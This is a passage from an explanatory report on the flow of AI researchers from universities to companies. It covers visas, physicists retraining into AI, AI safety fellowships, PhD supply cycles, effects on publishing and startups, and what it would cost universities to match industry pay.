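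Suppose a third of applications win. A graduate who goes straight to a company can enter about three lotteries before the student visa runs out, and has a good chance of winning one:

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 \approx 70\%$$

Someone who spends the first two of those years as a postdoc and then joins a company can enter only one lottery, with a 33% chance of winning. So the rules favour people who go into industry immediately, while universities remain an option for those who lose. The rules can also make it hard to leave a university, because a researcher on a university's H-1B visa who wants to join a company full-time usually has to enter the lottery.

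Large companies have an advantage over startups in hiring foreign researchers, because they can move someone who loses the H-1B visa lottery to an office in London or Toronto and try again later. They can also pay lawyers to apply for an O-1 visa, which is for people of "extraordinary ability" and has no annual limit. Published articles, awards and experience judging other people's work all count as evidence, so an ICLR paper can help a foreign researcher get the visa as well as the job.

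In September 2025, the US government introduced a $100,000 payment for many new H-1B applications for people outside the country. While it applies, the payment favours rich employers. It is about a quarter of a new recruit's annual pay at a top AI lab, but more than a postdoc earns in a year. It is hard to say how much any of these rules change the flow from universities to AI companies, and the payroll data can't show it because they record birthplace, not visas.

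### The best researchers or the most willing?

Companies could end up with strong AI researchers because they pick them, or because those researchers tend to want company jobs. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues saw signs of "cherry-picking" in their 2021 paper. On average, researchers in industry received twice as many citations as those in academia while publishing less. But citations are a poor measure of who was better when hired, since a paper may attract attention because it comes from Google.

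Publication records from before the move are more useful. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who went to the six firms had been publishing in AI at almost twice the rate of those who took tenure-track jobs. In most other areas of computing, the two groups' publication rates were much closer. The firms were therefore hiring the most productive AI researchers, who aren't necessarily the best computer scientists. The difference in AI could also partly reflect who wanted to work at these firms, because someone hoping for a job at Google has a good reason to write more AI papers before applying.

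The ICLR experiment is the best evidence that companies select which academics move to industry. An editor's decision to accept a paper doesn't suddenly make its authors want to work in industry, so willingness alone can't explain why acceptance changed where they went. It might explain a little, if acceptance gave some authors the confidence to apply.

Willingness still affects the size of the result, because researchers move only if they get an offer and take it. If acceptance raises everyone's chance of an offer by 10 points, and 90% of men but only 20% of women would take the job, moves rise by 9 points for men and 2 for women, even though the companies treat them identically. The same numbers would appear if men and women were equally willing but companies made far more offers to men. The difference matters to a university trying to keep its researchers, because a better academic job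 might persuade someone who is undecided about an offer but wouldn't affect whether someone without one stays.

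## How do researchers from other disciplines get into AI?

Most researchers who come to AI from another science probably do so early in their careers, after teaching themselves machine learning or spending a few months in a fellowship. Physicists are the best-documented group. Of the roughly 1,950 people who earned an American physics PhD in 2023–24, about 170 were probably developing machine-learning models in a lasting job by the following winter. The mathematicians and economists who made headlines in 2026 were a few senior hires, some for work that has little to do with building AI.

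### What physicists already know

Some of the mathematics of AI came from physics. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a neural network in terms of energy and stable states. Three years later Geoffrey Hinton, David Ackley and Terry Sejnowski used statistical physics to develop the Boltzmann machine, another neural network. In *这届AI大佬，都是学物理的*, a Chinese feature on physicists in AI, 周享玥 (2026) reports that Sejnowski had started out in general relativity and had been Hopfield's PhD student.

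The Boltzmann machine takes its name from a formula for the probability that a physical system is in state *i*, given the energy *E* of each state and the temperature *T*:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{-E_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-E_j/T}}$$

Language models use the same formula to choose the next word, with each word's score in place of –*E*. If only two words are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. Engineers still call this setting the temperature. Physicists and statisticians will both recognise much of what is in a machine-learning textbook.

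Physicists are also used to measuring how one quantity changes with another over a very wide range. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei, who had all trained in physics and later helped to found Anthropic, did this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper with several colleagues. They trained models of many sizes and found that the error *L* in predicting the next word fell steadily as the number of adjustable parameters *N* grew:

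$$L \propto N^{-0.076}$$

A model ten times larger has an error about 16% lower, because 10 to the power –0.076 is 0.84. A lab could therefore train small, cheap models to forecast how well an expensive one would do. Kaplan later said that physics had helped most by teaching him to look for the biggest trends and describe them precisely.

Other skills depend more on the subfield. Particle physicists and astronomers often run analyses across thousands of processors, and they spend much of their time checking whether an exciting signal is really a fault in the equipment. Such checking is useful at an AI lab, where an impressive result may come from a mistake in the test data. Neuroscientists are used to working out what a network of cells is doing from recordings of its activity. As a PhD student at Princeton, Amodei built a device to record many cells in the retina at once. Researchers who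 study the inner workings of language models face a similar problem, but they can read every artificial neuron. Biologists who analyse genomes know how to handle large, noisy datasets, but those who work mostly at the laboratory bench have fewer skills that transfer.

### What they have to learn

The skill these researchers most often lack is software engineering. A physicist might write a program to analyse one dataset and never open it again after publishing the paper. At an AI lab, hundreds of people may depend on the same code, so a newcomer has to learn to test it, review other people's changes and avoid breaking colleagues' experiments. Newcomers also have to learn to train a neural network, work out why training has failed and compare two models fairly.

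The American Physical Society's *Career Profile* lists experience in programming, machine learning or databases as the extra training physicists need for data science. Companies care just as much about flexible problem-solving, collaboration and communication as about technical skill, according to Physics Today's *Career choices in uncertain times*.

People have filled these gaps in different ways. Jiang Xu, a physics PhD student, learned Python and machine learning from online courses after seeing the Go program AlphaGo in 2016. Jiang then did open-source projects, found an AI job in Silicon Valley and joined OpenAI a year later. Kaplan was a physics professor at Johns Hopkins and began studying machine learning part-time in 2018. Misha Laskin retrained during a postdoc at Berkeley before joining Google DeepMind. Yao Shunyu needed no retraining period and left a postdoc in theoretical physics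 after two weeks in 2024 to work on Claude at Anthropic.

All four physicists said they moved mainly because physics research progressed slowly or had little impact. Yao described their own PhD papers to interviewers as work that nobody would call bad but that had almost no effect on the world. None of the four gave pay as the main reason in 周享玥's account. That is only weak evidence that pay didn't matter, and the account leaves out physicists who tried to enter AI and failed.

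Anthropic went further than most employers in recruiting physicists. About two thirds of its first 15 or so employees had physics PhDs, according to its president, Daniela Amodei. The company also had an internal "Physicist Pipeline" that recruited strong quantitative thinkers and taught them machine learning. In 2023 Dario Amodei said the company had perhaps 30 to 40 physicists, and that they usually learned machine learning quickly. Some of the founders already knew one another from physics, though, so friendship is probably part of the reason so many early employees were physicists.

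### Where new physics PhDs work

The American Institute of Physics (AIP) surveys new graduates in the winter after they finish. *Careers by the numbers* (Fitzgerald, 2024) reports that American universities awarded an average of 1,900 physics PhDs a year in 2021 and 2022. About 14% left the country. The rest split roughly evenly between postdocs and what AIP calls potentially permanent positions.

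About 72% of the postdocs worked in academia. Of the people in potentially permanent jobs, 15% worked in academia and 73% in the private sector. About 63% of the potentially permanent jobs were outside physics. No two fields outside physics together accounted for more than 35% of all the potentially permanent jobs, so at most about a third of the people in those jobs can have gone into software and data science.

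Physicists were already moving away from postdocs before the current AI boom. The share of new physics PhDs who took one fell from 67% in 2004 to 45% for the class of 2016 (Mulvey and Pold, 2019, *Physics Doctorates*). It was still about half in 2021 and 2022, so the rapid growth of AI in between didn't produce another large fall.

Pay gives physicists a reason to leave, though a smaller one than computer scientists have. Gary (2025), in *Business, STEM jobs offer strong starting salaries to new physics PhDs*, reports that new physics PhDs in potentially permanent jobs had median starting salaries of at least $115,000 in software, data science, engineering and physics, $132,000 in business, and just over $60,000 in physics education. These figures cover the classes of 2018 to 2022, so they aren't directly comparable with the $180,000 that new computing PhDs expected in industry in 2024. APS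 gives a lower starting range for data science, $80,000 to $100,000, and a mid-career range of $160,000 to $180,000, but that job is also open to some people with only a bachelor's degree.

### How many physicists build AI?

In its survey of the class of 2023–24, AIP asked for the first time whether graduates used AI at work or developed it. Almost one in five new PhDs in the workforce were developing AI, as were one in 12 new bachelor's graduates, according to APS News' *AIP report* (2025). Only 263 PhDs answered the survey, so with sampling error alone, the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 24%.

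AIP counted anyone who develops AI models, including postdocs doing physics, so its figure doesn't mean that a fifth of physicists go to work for AI companies. In *AI Use Among Physics Degree Recipients* (Mulvey, 2025), one postdoc describes building large models to estimate the distances to galaxies. Another respondent was an engineer developing camera-based detection for self-driving vehicles, which is much closer to what most people mean by an AI job.

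A second result from the survey allows a better estimate. About 40% of the PhDs in potentially permanent jobs regularly used AI tools, and nearly half of those users were developing machine-learning models with them. If the class of 2023–24 left the country and took postdocs at the same rates as the classes of 2021 and 2022, the number is roughly:

$$1{,}950 \times 0.86 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 \approx 170$$

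The five numbers are the year's PhDs, the share who stayed in the United States, the share of those with permanent jobs, the share of those jobholders who used AI tools, and the share of those users who developed models. The result is about 9% of the class. Some of the 170 will work on AI only part of the time, and a few will be in universities or government laboratories. But the survey misses anyone who moves to AI after a postdoc. If half of the postdocs eventually left academia and a fifth of those went into AI, the total would rise by about 85.

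By comparison, between 800 and 1,500 new computing PhDs enter American industry each year, although many don't work on AI either. Physics seems to supply some of the people with doctorates in AI, but fewer than computing does.

More new physicists now leave the US than go straight into permanent AI jobs. Among 2024–25 graduates, 29% of foreign citizens and 12% of US citizens left, up from 16% and 9% a year earlier (Feder, 2026, *Young scientists in US reconsider their future*). The class had 2,067 members (Mulvey, 2026, *Roster of Physics Departments with Enrollment and Degree Data, 2025*). If half were foreign citizens, about 420 people left, some 180 more than from the previous class. The disruption of 2025 therefore seems to have added about as many emigrants as there are physicists who go straight into permanent AI jobs.

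### Mathematicians and life scientists

There seems to be no comparable count for mathematics or the life sciences. American universities award roughly as many doctorates in mathematics and statistics as in physics, and about four times as many in biology and biomedicine.

Mathematicians have a strong financial reason to consider industry, where new PhDs expected a median salary of $150,000 in 2024, though many of those jobs are in finance. Those who work on probability or optimisation can use much of what they know in machine learning. AI companies also recruit people from purer fields, who may have no directly relevant knowledge. OpenAI has hired people who studied black holes, string theory and pure mathematics, according to 爱范儿.

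Life scientists more often enter AI through a problem in their own subject. Google DeepMind, for example, hired biologists, and its best-known scientific project, AlphaFold, predicts the shapes of proteins. John Jumper, who led AlphaFold, had a doctorate in theoretical chemistry. DeepMind later moved Jumper and his colleague Jonas Adler to a team working on AI's coding ability, and both have since joined Anthropic. A scientist hired for knowledge of proteins can end up working on general AI models, though few biologists start with Jumper's computing skills.

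Most biologists would need more retraining than most physicists, and they can find work closer to their field at drug companies and hospitals. They also gain less pay than computer scientists do by choosing industry over a postdoc, though still about $60,000 a year. If biology PhDs entered AI at even a quarter of the rate of physics PhDs, about as many people would come from biology as from physics, so the lack of data on biologists is a serious gap.

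### From data science to AI safety fellowships

In the 2010s, several short programmes helped PhDs and postdocs move from academia into data science. The best known in the United States was Insight, founded in 2012. Fellows spent seven weeks building their own data project with advice from people in the industry, then presented it to companies and interviewed for jobs. Insight charged fellows nothing and earned its money from the companies that hired them.

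ASI Data Science, which changed its name to Faculty in 2019, began a similar fellowship in London in 2014. Fellows with science doctorates spent eight weeks training in commercial data science and completing a project for a company, which could then offer them a job. Both programmes mainly prepared people to analyse data for businesses, for example to predict which customers would cancel a subscription, so they were a route into the wider AI workforce more than into research at an AI lab.

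Today's fellowships focus more on research, and some of the largest are in AI safety. MATS, which began in 2021, matches applicants with an experienced researcher in the field. Some mentors give applicants a trial research task before choosing whom to take. Those accepted spend about 12 weeks on a project, mostly in Berkeley or London, and the strongest can apply for an extension of six months or more. Recent rounds have taken around 100 people. MATS says about 80% of its earlier alumni work on AI safety in companies, universities, charities and government.

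The four-month Anthropic Fellows Program doesn't require a PhD or previous experience in AI safety, but applicants must program well in Python and pass technical tests and interviews. Each fellow works with a mentor on a project meant to end in a public paper. Anthropic says that more than 80% of its first group produced papers and more than 40% later joined the company full-time. It had planned to take 10 to 15 people in that group, so 40% would be about five people.

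The stipends differ a great deal:

| Position | Length | Pay per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing postdoc | One year, often renewable | $1,279 | $66,504 |
| MATS | 12 weeks | About $1,200 | About $14,400 |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Four months | $3,850 | About $65,000 |

MATS pays about the same rate as a postdoc position, so a postdoc who joins gives up little money at first but has no guaranteed income after three months. An Anthropic fellow earns almost a postdoc's yearly salary in four months. Both programmes also pay for computing, which a physicist retraining at home would struggle to afford.

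High placement rates don't show how much a fellowship helps. If a programme picks the best 10 of 300 applicants, most of the 10 might have found jobs without it. The sensible test would be to follow applicants who were narrowly rejected, much as Miserocchi and colleagues did with conference papers. These programmes also take many computer scientists, so only some of their places go to people changing fields.

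OpenAI's residency is another route. The PIBBSS fellowship, now run by Principles of Intelligence, was designed to bring researchers from subjects such as biology and physics into AI safety. Together, these programmes probably have places for several hundred people a year. That matters in a small field like AI safety but is tiny compared with the number of scientists looking for permanent work.

### A Fields medallist and three economists

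Jacob Tsimerman, the Toronto mathematician who joined OpenAI's safety division after winning the Fields Medal in July 2026, is the best-known recent case of a researcher moving into AI from another discipline. He worked in number theory until recently and is now changing focus to AI, according to the Harvard Society of Fellows' *Former Junior Fellow Jacob Tsimerman Awarded Fields Medal* (2026). The prize recognised his part in proving the André–Oort conjecture, a problem in geometry and number theory with no obvious connection to AI safety.

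Tsimerman's reasons seem to have more to do with AI than with pay. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reports that he considers AI safety the most important issue of our time. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) describes a mathematician who loves being the first to solve hard problems and now worries that mathematics is in jeopardy. Someone with that worry has less to give up by leaving. No one has published what OpenAI offered, so how much the money mattered is unknown.

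It isn't clear whether Tsimerman has left academia. BetaKit reports that he is leaving the university, while Tiku reports a leave of absence.

Google and Anthropic hired three economics professors between May and July. Alexander Imas of Chicago went to Google, while Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of Virginia went to Anthropic. All three are on leave from their universities, and so is OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji of Duke. The companies want them to study how AI affects jobs and the economy, and to produce research that governments and businesses will read. The economists are not AI engineers or research scientists who design new models.

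Besides better pay and perhaps stock options, the economists get data that few outsiders can see, such as how people use AI models at work. The data may be less informative than they sound. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time, had to explain to policymakers that a worker's conversations with ChatGPT provide only partial information.

These hires attract attention because the people are eminent, and they may have a large influence on what AI companies study. But they are weak evidence of how a typical mathematician or economist gets into AI. The Atlantic counted 80 professors at four AI companies, a total that built up over years and includes computer scientists. Even that total is less than half the estimated number of physicists who start developing machine-learning models in permanent jobs each year.

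### How much of the surplus does AI absorb?

A noticeable minority of the people who leave physics go into AI. At the rates seen in 2021 and 2022, about 530 of the class of 2023–24 would have taken permanent jobs outside physics. Even if all 170 of the model developers were in that group, they would make up only a third of it. The others went into engineering, finance, medical work, teaching and software unrelated to AI.

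The share is almost certainly smaller in chemistry and biology. About 900 chemists start a postdoc each year, and even if every place on the AI fellowships went to one of them, hundreds would not get a place.

Researchers from other disciplines are held back more by competition than by a lack of AI jobs. In 2025, American employers posted about 160 advertisements for AI development jobs for every new physics PhD. But a physicist applying for an engineering post competes with people who have spent years writing software, and one applying for a research post at an AI lab competes with specialists who have published at AI conferences.

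Coding agents could make the move easier, because a physicist with good ideas and poor software habits can now get much more done. But they could also reduce the number of ordinary engineering jobs through which people like Jiang entered the field. AIP could show which effect is larger by continuing to ask its question about AI development, particularly if it separates postdocs doing physics from people employed to build AI.

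## Does the flow to industry weaken its own source, and can universities respond?

The flow to industry doesn't seem to have reduced the number of people American universities train in computing so far. In 2025 they awarded a record number of doctorates and had far more applicants than places. New enrolment fell sharply that year, but the number of professors who had left for companies was too small to explain the drop. The evidence of harm to what universities produce is stronger. Researchers who join companies publish much less, and students at universities that lost tenured AI professors later founded fewer AI startups. Universities could match ordinary industry pay at a moderate cost, but could match top pay for only a few people.

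### Booms and gluts

High pay for AI researchers could attract more students into PhDs, which would increase the supply of researchers after a delay. But it could also help companies hire away the professors who train those students, which would shrink the supply just when demand is highest.

Economists describe the first effect with the cobweb model, named for the pattern it traces on a graph of supply and demand. Freeman's *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976) applied it to American engineers, and the National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) explains the steps. When demand jumps, as it did after the United States founded NASA in 1958, training new engineers takes years, so pay rises and employers complain of a shortage. The high pay draws more students into engineering. When they graduate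 about four years later, pay drops and people start to talk of a glut. Fewer students then enrol, and engineers become scarce again.

A PhD takes longer than an engineering degree, so the cycle should be slower. Suppose 1,000 people a year finish AI PhDs and start work at $150,000. Each additional graduate lowers starting pay by $50, and each additional $1,000 of pay attracts ten more people into a PhD, which takes six years. An AI boom then makes companies willing to pay $60,000 more for the same number of graduates. Starting pay *W* and the number of graduates *N* become:

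$$W = 260{,}000 - 50N \qquad\qquad N_{\text{six years later}} = 1{,}000 + \frac{W - 150{,}000}{100}$$

| Years after the boom starts | Graduates a year | Starting pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $210,000 |
| 6 | 1,600 | $180,000 |
| 12 | 1,300 | $195,000 |
| 18 | 1,450 | $187,500 |
| Long run | 1,400 | $190,000 |

The first group of students chose a PhD when pay was $210,000 and graduated when it was $180,000. In this example, each swing is half the size of the one before. If each additional $1,000 attracted more than 20 people, the swings would grow instead.

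These students repeat the same mistake every six years because they assume that today's pay will last. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, argued that real students look ahead. In their model, someone who sees that engineering schools are full expects strong competition for jobs at graduation and is less likely to enrol. If the students in the example could foresee the outcome, 1,400 of them would start a PhD straight away and there would be no glut. Ryoo and Rosen found that enrolment responded strongly to career prospects and that a model in which students have some foresight fitted the American data reasonably well.

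Their evidence comes from engineers, most of whom need only a bachelor's degree. PhD students have to forecast further ahead. Blume-Kohout and Clack (2013) note in *Are Graduate Students Rational?* that earlier research on graduate students in science and engineering had favoured the cobweb model.

The National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000), which reports on a workshop that discussed Ryoo and Rosen's work, raises a more basic objection. Professors with research grants need students to staff their projects, so more grant money can increase the number of PhD students even when employers don't want more PhDs. Biomedical science may be an example. *Navigating the path to a biomedical science career* reports that applications and enrolment in the field held steady while the proportion of available positions fell.

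Employers can also avoid the six-year wait. The National Academy of Engineering points out that they can hire engineers from abroad within about a year, which shortens the cycles and reduces the swings in pay. Postdocs are another source, since they have finished their training and can move as soon as pay rises.

### More applicants but fewer new students

The Computing Research Association has the best current figures for testing the two predictions. They come from the same 63 departments each year:

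| | Earlier | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD applications from abroad | 15,469 (2022) | 29,071 | +88% |
| Domestic PhD applications | 4,444 (2022) | 6,419 | +44% |
| New computer science PhD students | About 1,700 (2024) | 1,446 | –15% |
| All computer science PhD students | 8,059 (2020) | 10,056 | +25% |
| Computer science doctorates awarded | 897 (2020) | 1,351 | +51% |

The rise in applications matches the cobweb model's prediction, but pay may not be the cause. Some applicants may find AI interesting, or want to avoid a weak job market for people with bachelor's degrees. Applications can also rise without any new applicants. If 1,000 people each apply to 12 departments instead of eight, the number of applications rises by 50%.

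The fall in new students doesn't fit the simple model, in which anyone who wants to train can do so. PhD applicants need an offer, and few get one from any given department. Across all the departments that replied in 2025, 47,267 applications led to 5,955 offers and 3,140 new students. The true acceptance rate is a little lower than these figures imply, because some departments reported offers but not applications. With about eight applications for every offer, higher industry pay mostly adds applicants, while the number of people trained depends on the number of places.

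The Computing Research Association (CRA) attributes the record number of doctorates to the large classes that entered between 2020 and 2022, and thinks the number may now be close to its peak. That seems too early, because a computing PhD typically takes about seven years. Many of the 1,714 people who entered in 2021, the largest class so far, should still be studying, so the number of doctorates could keep rising until about 2028. In its overall report on the survey, CRA expects the smaller class that entered in 2025 to reduce the number of graduates in the early 2030s.

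Only 95 more people started a computer science PhD in 2025 than finished one, yet total enrolment rose by about 5%, or nearly 500 people. Some students may enter without being counted as new, perhaps by moving up from a master's degree. The 15% fall is therefore probably real but less exact than it looks.

### Funding, supervisors or visas?

Most computing PhD students in America come from abroad, so visa problems could reduce enrolment. CRA mentions visas as a likely reason for the fall in master's enrolment but not for the fall in PhD enrolment. International students received 71% of PhD offers in 2025 and made up 69% of the new students whose residency is known. If visa problems had kept many of them out, their share of new students should be much lower than their share of offers. The data can't rule out that departments made fewer offers abroad because they expected visa trouble.

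A shortage of supervisors probably explains some of the fall. The number of tenure-track and tenured professors dropped by 1% to 7% in 2025, depending on rank. If each remaining professor had taken on as many new students as before, the loss of professors would account for less than half of the 15% fall.

Companies caused very little of that shortage. CRA's departments lost only 20 of their roughly 4,000 professors to non-academic jobs in 2025. There were about 0.6 new PhD students per professor that year, so 20 departures would remove about 12 places. Even the 80 professors whom The Atlantic counted at four AI companies would account for about 50 places a year, or 100 if they had supervised twice as many students as their colleagues. By comparison, the departments took on more than 3,000 new students.

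That leaves funding as the most likely explanation for much of the fall. Universities usually promise PhD students several years of support, and they were choosing the class of 2025 while the federal government was cancelling grants. They also had a record number of existing students to pay. This inference rests on timing and on ruling out other explanations, so it is far from proof. A better test would be whether the departments that relied most on federal grants cut admissions the most.

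The number of students therefore provides little support for the idea that companies are hiring away too many of the teachers. The quality of students' training could still be suffering, because companies tend to hire prominent researchers.

### What students lose when an AI professor leaves

In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2022), Gofman and Jin tested whether the departure of AI professors affects the startups their universities' students go on to found. The final version appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024.

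The economists searched LinkedIn for AI professors, partly by looking up 7,650 people who had reviewed papers or served on committees for major AI conferences. They found 211 tenured or tenure-track professors at North American universities who had joined a company or founded a startup between 2004 and 2018. One left in 2004, while 40 left in 2017 and another 40 in 2018. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22 of the 211, and Carnegie Mellon lost 16. At the universities that lost professors, those who left accounted for almost 19% of all citations to AI professors by 2018, up from about 5% before 2012.

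Gofman and Jin then counted the people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and later founded AI startups. There were 504 of them. The main comparison was:

$$\ln(1 + F) = \text{university} + \text{year} + \beta D + \varphi R$$

*F* is the number of a university's graduates in one year who later founded AI startups. *D* is the average yearly share of its AI professors who left in the six years before those students graduated, and *R* is the ranking of its computer science department. The university term removes lasting differences between universities, such as Stanford's location in Silicon Valley, and the year term removes changes that affected every university. A negative β means a university produced fewer founders than usual after losing more professors than usual.

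The effect came from the departures of tenured professors. When the share of them leaving was one standard deviation higher, the number of founders was about 5% lower. At a university with seven AI professors, the sample average, an increase of that size is roughly equivalent to losing one professor in six years instead of none. The startups that students founded also raised about 20% less early funding, or $1.66 million less on average, when more tenured professors had left four to six years before graduation. The effects on the number of founders were strongest at the top ten departments and when the departing professors worked on deep learning.

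The economists ruled out several other explanations. Departures had no detectable effect on other information technology startups, so the universities were not getting worse at producing founders in general. A local slump is also unlikely, because 87% of the founders started their companies outside their university's city. The universities also continued to recruit good students. The economists counted 424 AI PhD students with prestigious fellowships and found no sign that fewer of them enrolled after professors left.

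Still, the effect on founders is small in absolute terms. The average university produced two AI founders every three years, so a 5% drop means one fewer every 30 years. The drop may be larger than 5%, because the economists used the logarithm of one plus the number of founders. At an average university, a 5% fall in that sum is a fall of about 13% in founders, or one fewer every 12 years.

The funding result, by contrast, seems too large. It implies that if a university with 30 AI professors lost one, its students' startups would raise 19% less. It is hard to believe that losing one professor in 30 would have such a large effect on companies that students start, on average, more than two years after graduating. Funding amounts were available for only 276 AI startups, so a few very large investments could have strongly influenced the estimate.

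The timing is also puzzling. Gofman and Jin found that departures four to six years before graduation did the most harm, and concluded that students suffer most when a professor leaves before they arrive. This fits students on two-year master's courses, but most PhD students are already enrolled six years before they graduate. PhD students suffered most, according to Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain*, an account of the research from Jin and Gofman's former university. The harm to them may come from losing a supervisor halfway through.

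The study's largest limitation for this question is that it counts startups. A student who would have founded a company may have joined Google instead, which would leave the AI workforce no smaller. The results are decent evidence that tenured AI professors pass on something useful to founders, but not that universities train fewer AI engineers or research scientists after professors leave.

### Missing papers

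The effect on publishing is much larger. AI researchers in the Becker Friedman Institute study wrote about 2.1 papers a year before they joined a company. Their output then fell by 65% relative to academics who changed universities. The share who published anything in a given year fell by 30 percentage points, from 65%.

Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers who moved to six large technology firms with those who took tenure-track jobs. After five years, the output of those who joined the firms had fallen by 46% in AI and about 65% in other areas of computing, relative to those on the tenure track. The economists estimate that 1,050 more AI papers and 1,978 more papers in other areas of computing would be published each year if researchers had not chosen these firms over academia.

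They advise caution with those totals. People who hope to join Google may publish unusually fast just before they apply, which would exaggerate the later fall. Or their output might have kept rising if they had stayed in academia, in which case the true loss is greater.

The totals also depend on who, if anyone, fills the academic job. If a researcher who would have published three papers a year goes to Google, and the university hires someone who publishes two, the public loses one paper a year, not three. There are far more PhDs than professorships, so someone else must fill many of these jobs. But universities left about a fifth of their assistant professor posts unfilled in 2025, so replacement is not automatic. The figure of 1,050 is probably an upper estimate, unless the output of the researchers who left was rising steeply.

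The loss of papers may matter more in some fields than in others. Outside AI, publishing fell most in databases, human-computer interaction, security and robotics. Miserocchi and colleagues worry that fewer independent researchers will check whether robots in hospitals and factories are safe. Within AI, publishing fell least in language processing, where companies have the greatest advantage in data and computing power.

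### What companies give back

Researchers who join companies also produce things that universities would not. In the Becker Friedman Institute data, they obtained 530% more patents, but from a low base of 0.06 a year. The average researcher lost about 1.35 papers a year and gained about 0.3 patents, or one patent for every four papers lost. The true increase in patents could be anywhere from about 120% to 1,700%.

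Patents are a poor measure of what the public gains, since they exist partly to stop others from using an invention. Published research and free tools are a stronger argument for industry. Google researchers published the transformer, and Google and Meta released TensorFlow and PyTorch, the software that many academics use to train neural networks. A professor who helps build a tool like that may do more for university research than one who writes two papers a year.

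Miserocchi and colleagues found some support for this in citations. People who moved to the six firms published less, but they became more likely to produce AI papers that ranked in the top tenth by citations. They became less likely to produce such highly cited papers in the rest of computing. The firms' fame may explain some of the AI papers' citations.

Many of the researchers also keep teaching. Of the 211 professors Gofman and Jin studied, 70 kept their university posts. Gofman and Jin counted these partial departures together with the complete ones, so their results don't show whether students do better when a professor stays part-time. Second jobs are slightly less common among academic AI researchers (11.5%) than among everyone employed in American higher education (12.8%).

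Other people come back. With about 70% of leavers still in industry within five years, up to 30% had returned to academia or disappeared from the payroll records. The profiles that Miserocchi and colleagues collected make it possible to compare the flows in each direction. In an average year, 5.9% of the people in academia moved to industry. Among those in industry, 0.6% of people at the six large firms and 1.7% of people at other companies moved to academia. Multiplying these rates by the number of yearly records in each group gives:

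$$\frac{651{,}567 \times 0.0173 + 108{,}822 \times 0.0056}{469{,}132 \times 0.0590} \approx 0.43$$

For every 100 moves from academia to industry, there were about 43 in the other direction, which is more than most accounts of a brain drain suggest. But not all of the people who moved to academia had worked there before, and some probably took teaching posts or short contracts. People at the six large firms, who include many of the researchers universities would most like to have back, rarely left for academia.

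### What it would cost to match industry pay

Universities can raise pay, though they can't stop companies from raising their offers. The cost depends on which offers universities try to match. The table compares several raises using American salaries from 2024 and 2025, including two months of summer pay for professors but not pensions or other benefits.

| Raise | Extra cost per person per year | People covered by $1 million a year |
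|---|---|---|
| PhD stipend from $37,000 to $45,000 | $8,000 | 125 |
| New assistant professor to the industry median ($180,000) | $24,000 | 42 |
| Postdoc to $100,000 | $33,500 | 30 |
| New assistant professor to a top AI lab's pay ($425,000) | $269,000 | 3 or 4 |
| Full professor to Meta's E6 average ($1.27 million) | $1.02 million | 1 |

Matching one senior offer from Meta costs as much as bringing 42 new assistant professors up to the industry median.

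The comparison is less lopsided for the country as a whole, because so few people get the top offers. In the Becker Friedman Institute data for 2011–2021, average pay was about $57,000 higher in industry than in academia, after adjusting for the mix of men and women. Closing that gap for all 12,000 academic AI researchers would cost about $680 million a year. That estimate is probably too high for professors alone, because students lower the academic average. Raising the best-paid 1%, or 120 people, from academia's top-1% pay threshold to industry's would cost about $190 million. These amounts are in 2015 dollars.

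The cheaper option is not necessarily better value. Universities would have to know which 120 people were about to receive such offers, and companies could respond by raising their bids. Raising one professor's pay to $1.9 million would also make colleagues question why they earn less.

Raises for everyone have a different weakness, since most of the money goes to people who would have stayed anyway. Suppose a university gives 100 academics under 40 an extra $24,000 a year each, for a total of $2.4 million a year. Six or seven of them would normally leave in a year. If the raise prevents a quarter of those departures, the university keeps one or two people in the first year, at a cost of about $1.5 million per person. The cost per person falls over time, as more people who would have left are still there. Offering raises only to people with outside offers is much cheaper, but it gives everyone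 else a reason to seek an outside offer.

Raising postdoc pay may be the most sensible of these raises, because postdocs face the widest pay gap with ordinary industry jobs. Ana, the invented graduate who needed at least a 14% chance of a professorship to justify a two-year postdoc at today's pay, would need only a 10% chance if the postdoc paid $100,000. In 2024 the US National Institutes of Health raised the minimum for new postdocs funded through its training awards to about $61,000, but that does little for computing postdocs, whose median pay is already $66,504.

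If grants stay the same size, higher pay also means fewer posts. A budget of $1 million pays for 15 postdocs at today's median salary or ten at $100,000. The same budget covers 27 PhD students at $37,000 or 22 at $45,000. A university could therefore improve retention and still train fewer researchers.

### Special chairs, leave and joint posts

Some governments pay for a small number of well-funded posts instead of raising academic pay generally. Canada began its CIFAR AI Chairs programme in 2017, and more than 100 researchers have held a chair. Germany created Humboldt AI professorships that provide up to €5 million over five years, most of it for research costs. Britain funds Turing AI Fellowships.

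These schemes have filled posts, but that is weak evidence that they keep researchers in universities. A professor in Montreal who accepts a chair may never have planned to leave. A fair test would compare retention among award holders and candidates who narrowly missed an award, but no such study seems to exist for any of the three schemes. There are still reasons to expect some benefit. The money buys staff, equipment and time away from teaching, and the professors at Tokyo Imperial University stayed for similar advantages while their pay fell behind.

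Granting leave costs a university less, because a professor who goes to an AI lab for two years usually draws no university salary. But being able to come back if the job disappoints makes leaving less risky, so a generous policy could increase the number who go. The university may be unable to hire a permanent replacement in the meantime, and if Joey Gonzalez at Berkeley is right, most of those on leave will never return. A strict limit on leave would make professors decide sooner, and some would choose the company.

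A joint post keeps the professor in touch with students, though perhaps not very often. Someone who spends 80% of the week at a company, as Yann LeCun did at Facebook, has one day left for the university. If that person has five PhD students and does nothing else that day, each student gets about an hour and a half a week. This may be fine for an experienced student who also gains access to the company's computers, but much worse for a first-year student. Universities could measure the effect by comparing how long students take to graduate before and after their supervisors take joint posts.

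### Public computers and European recruitment

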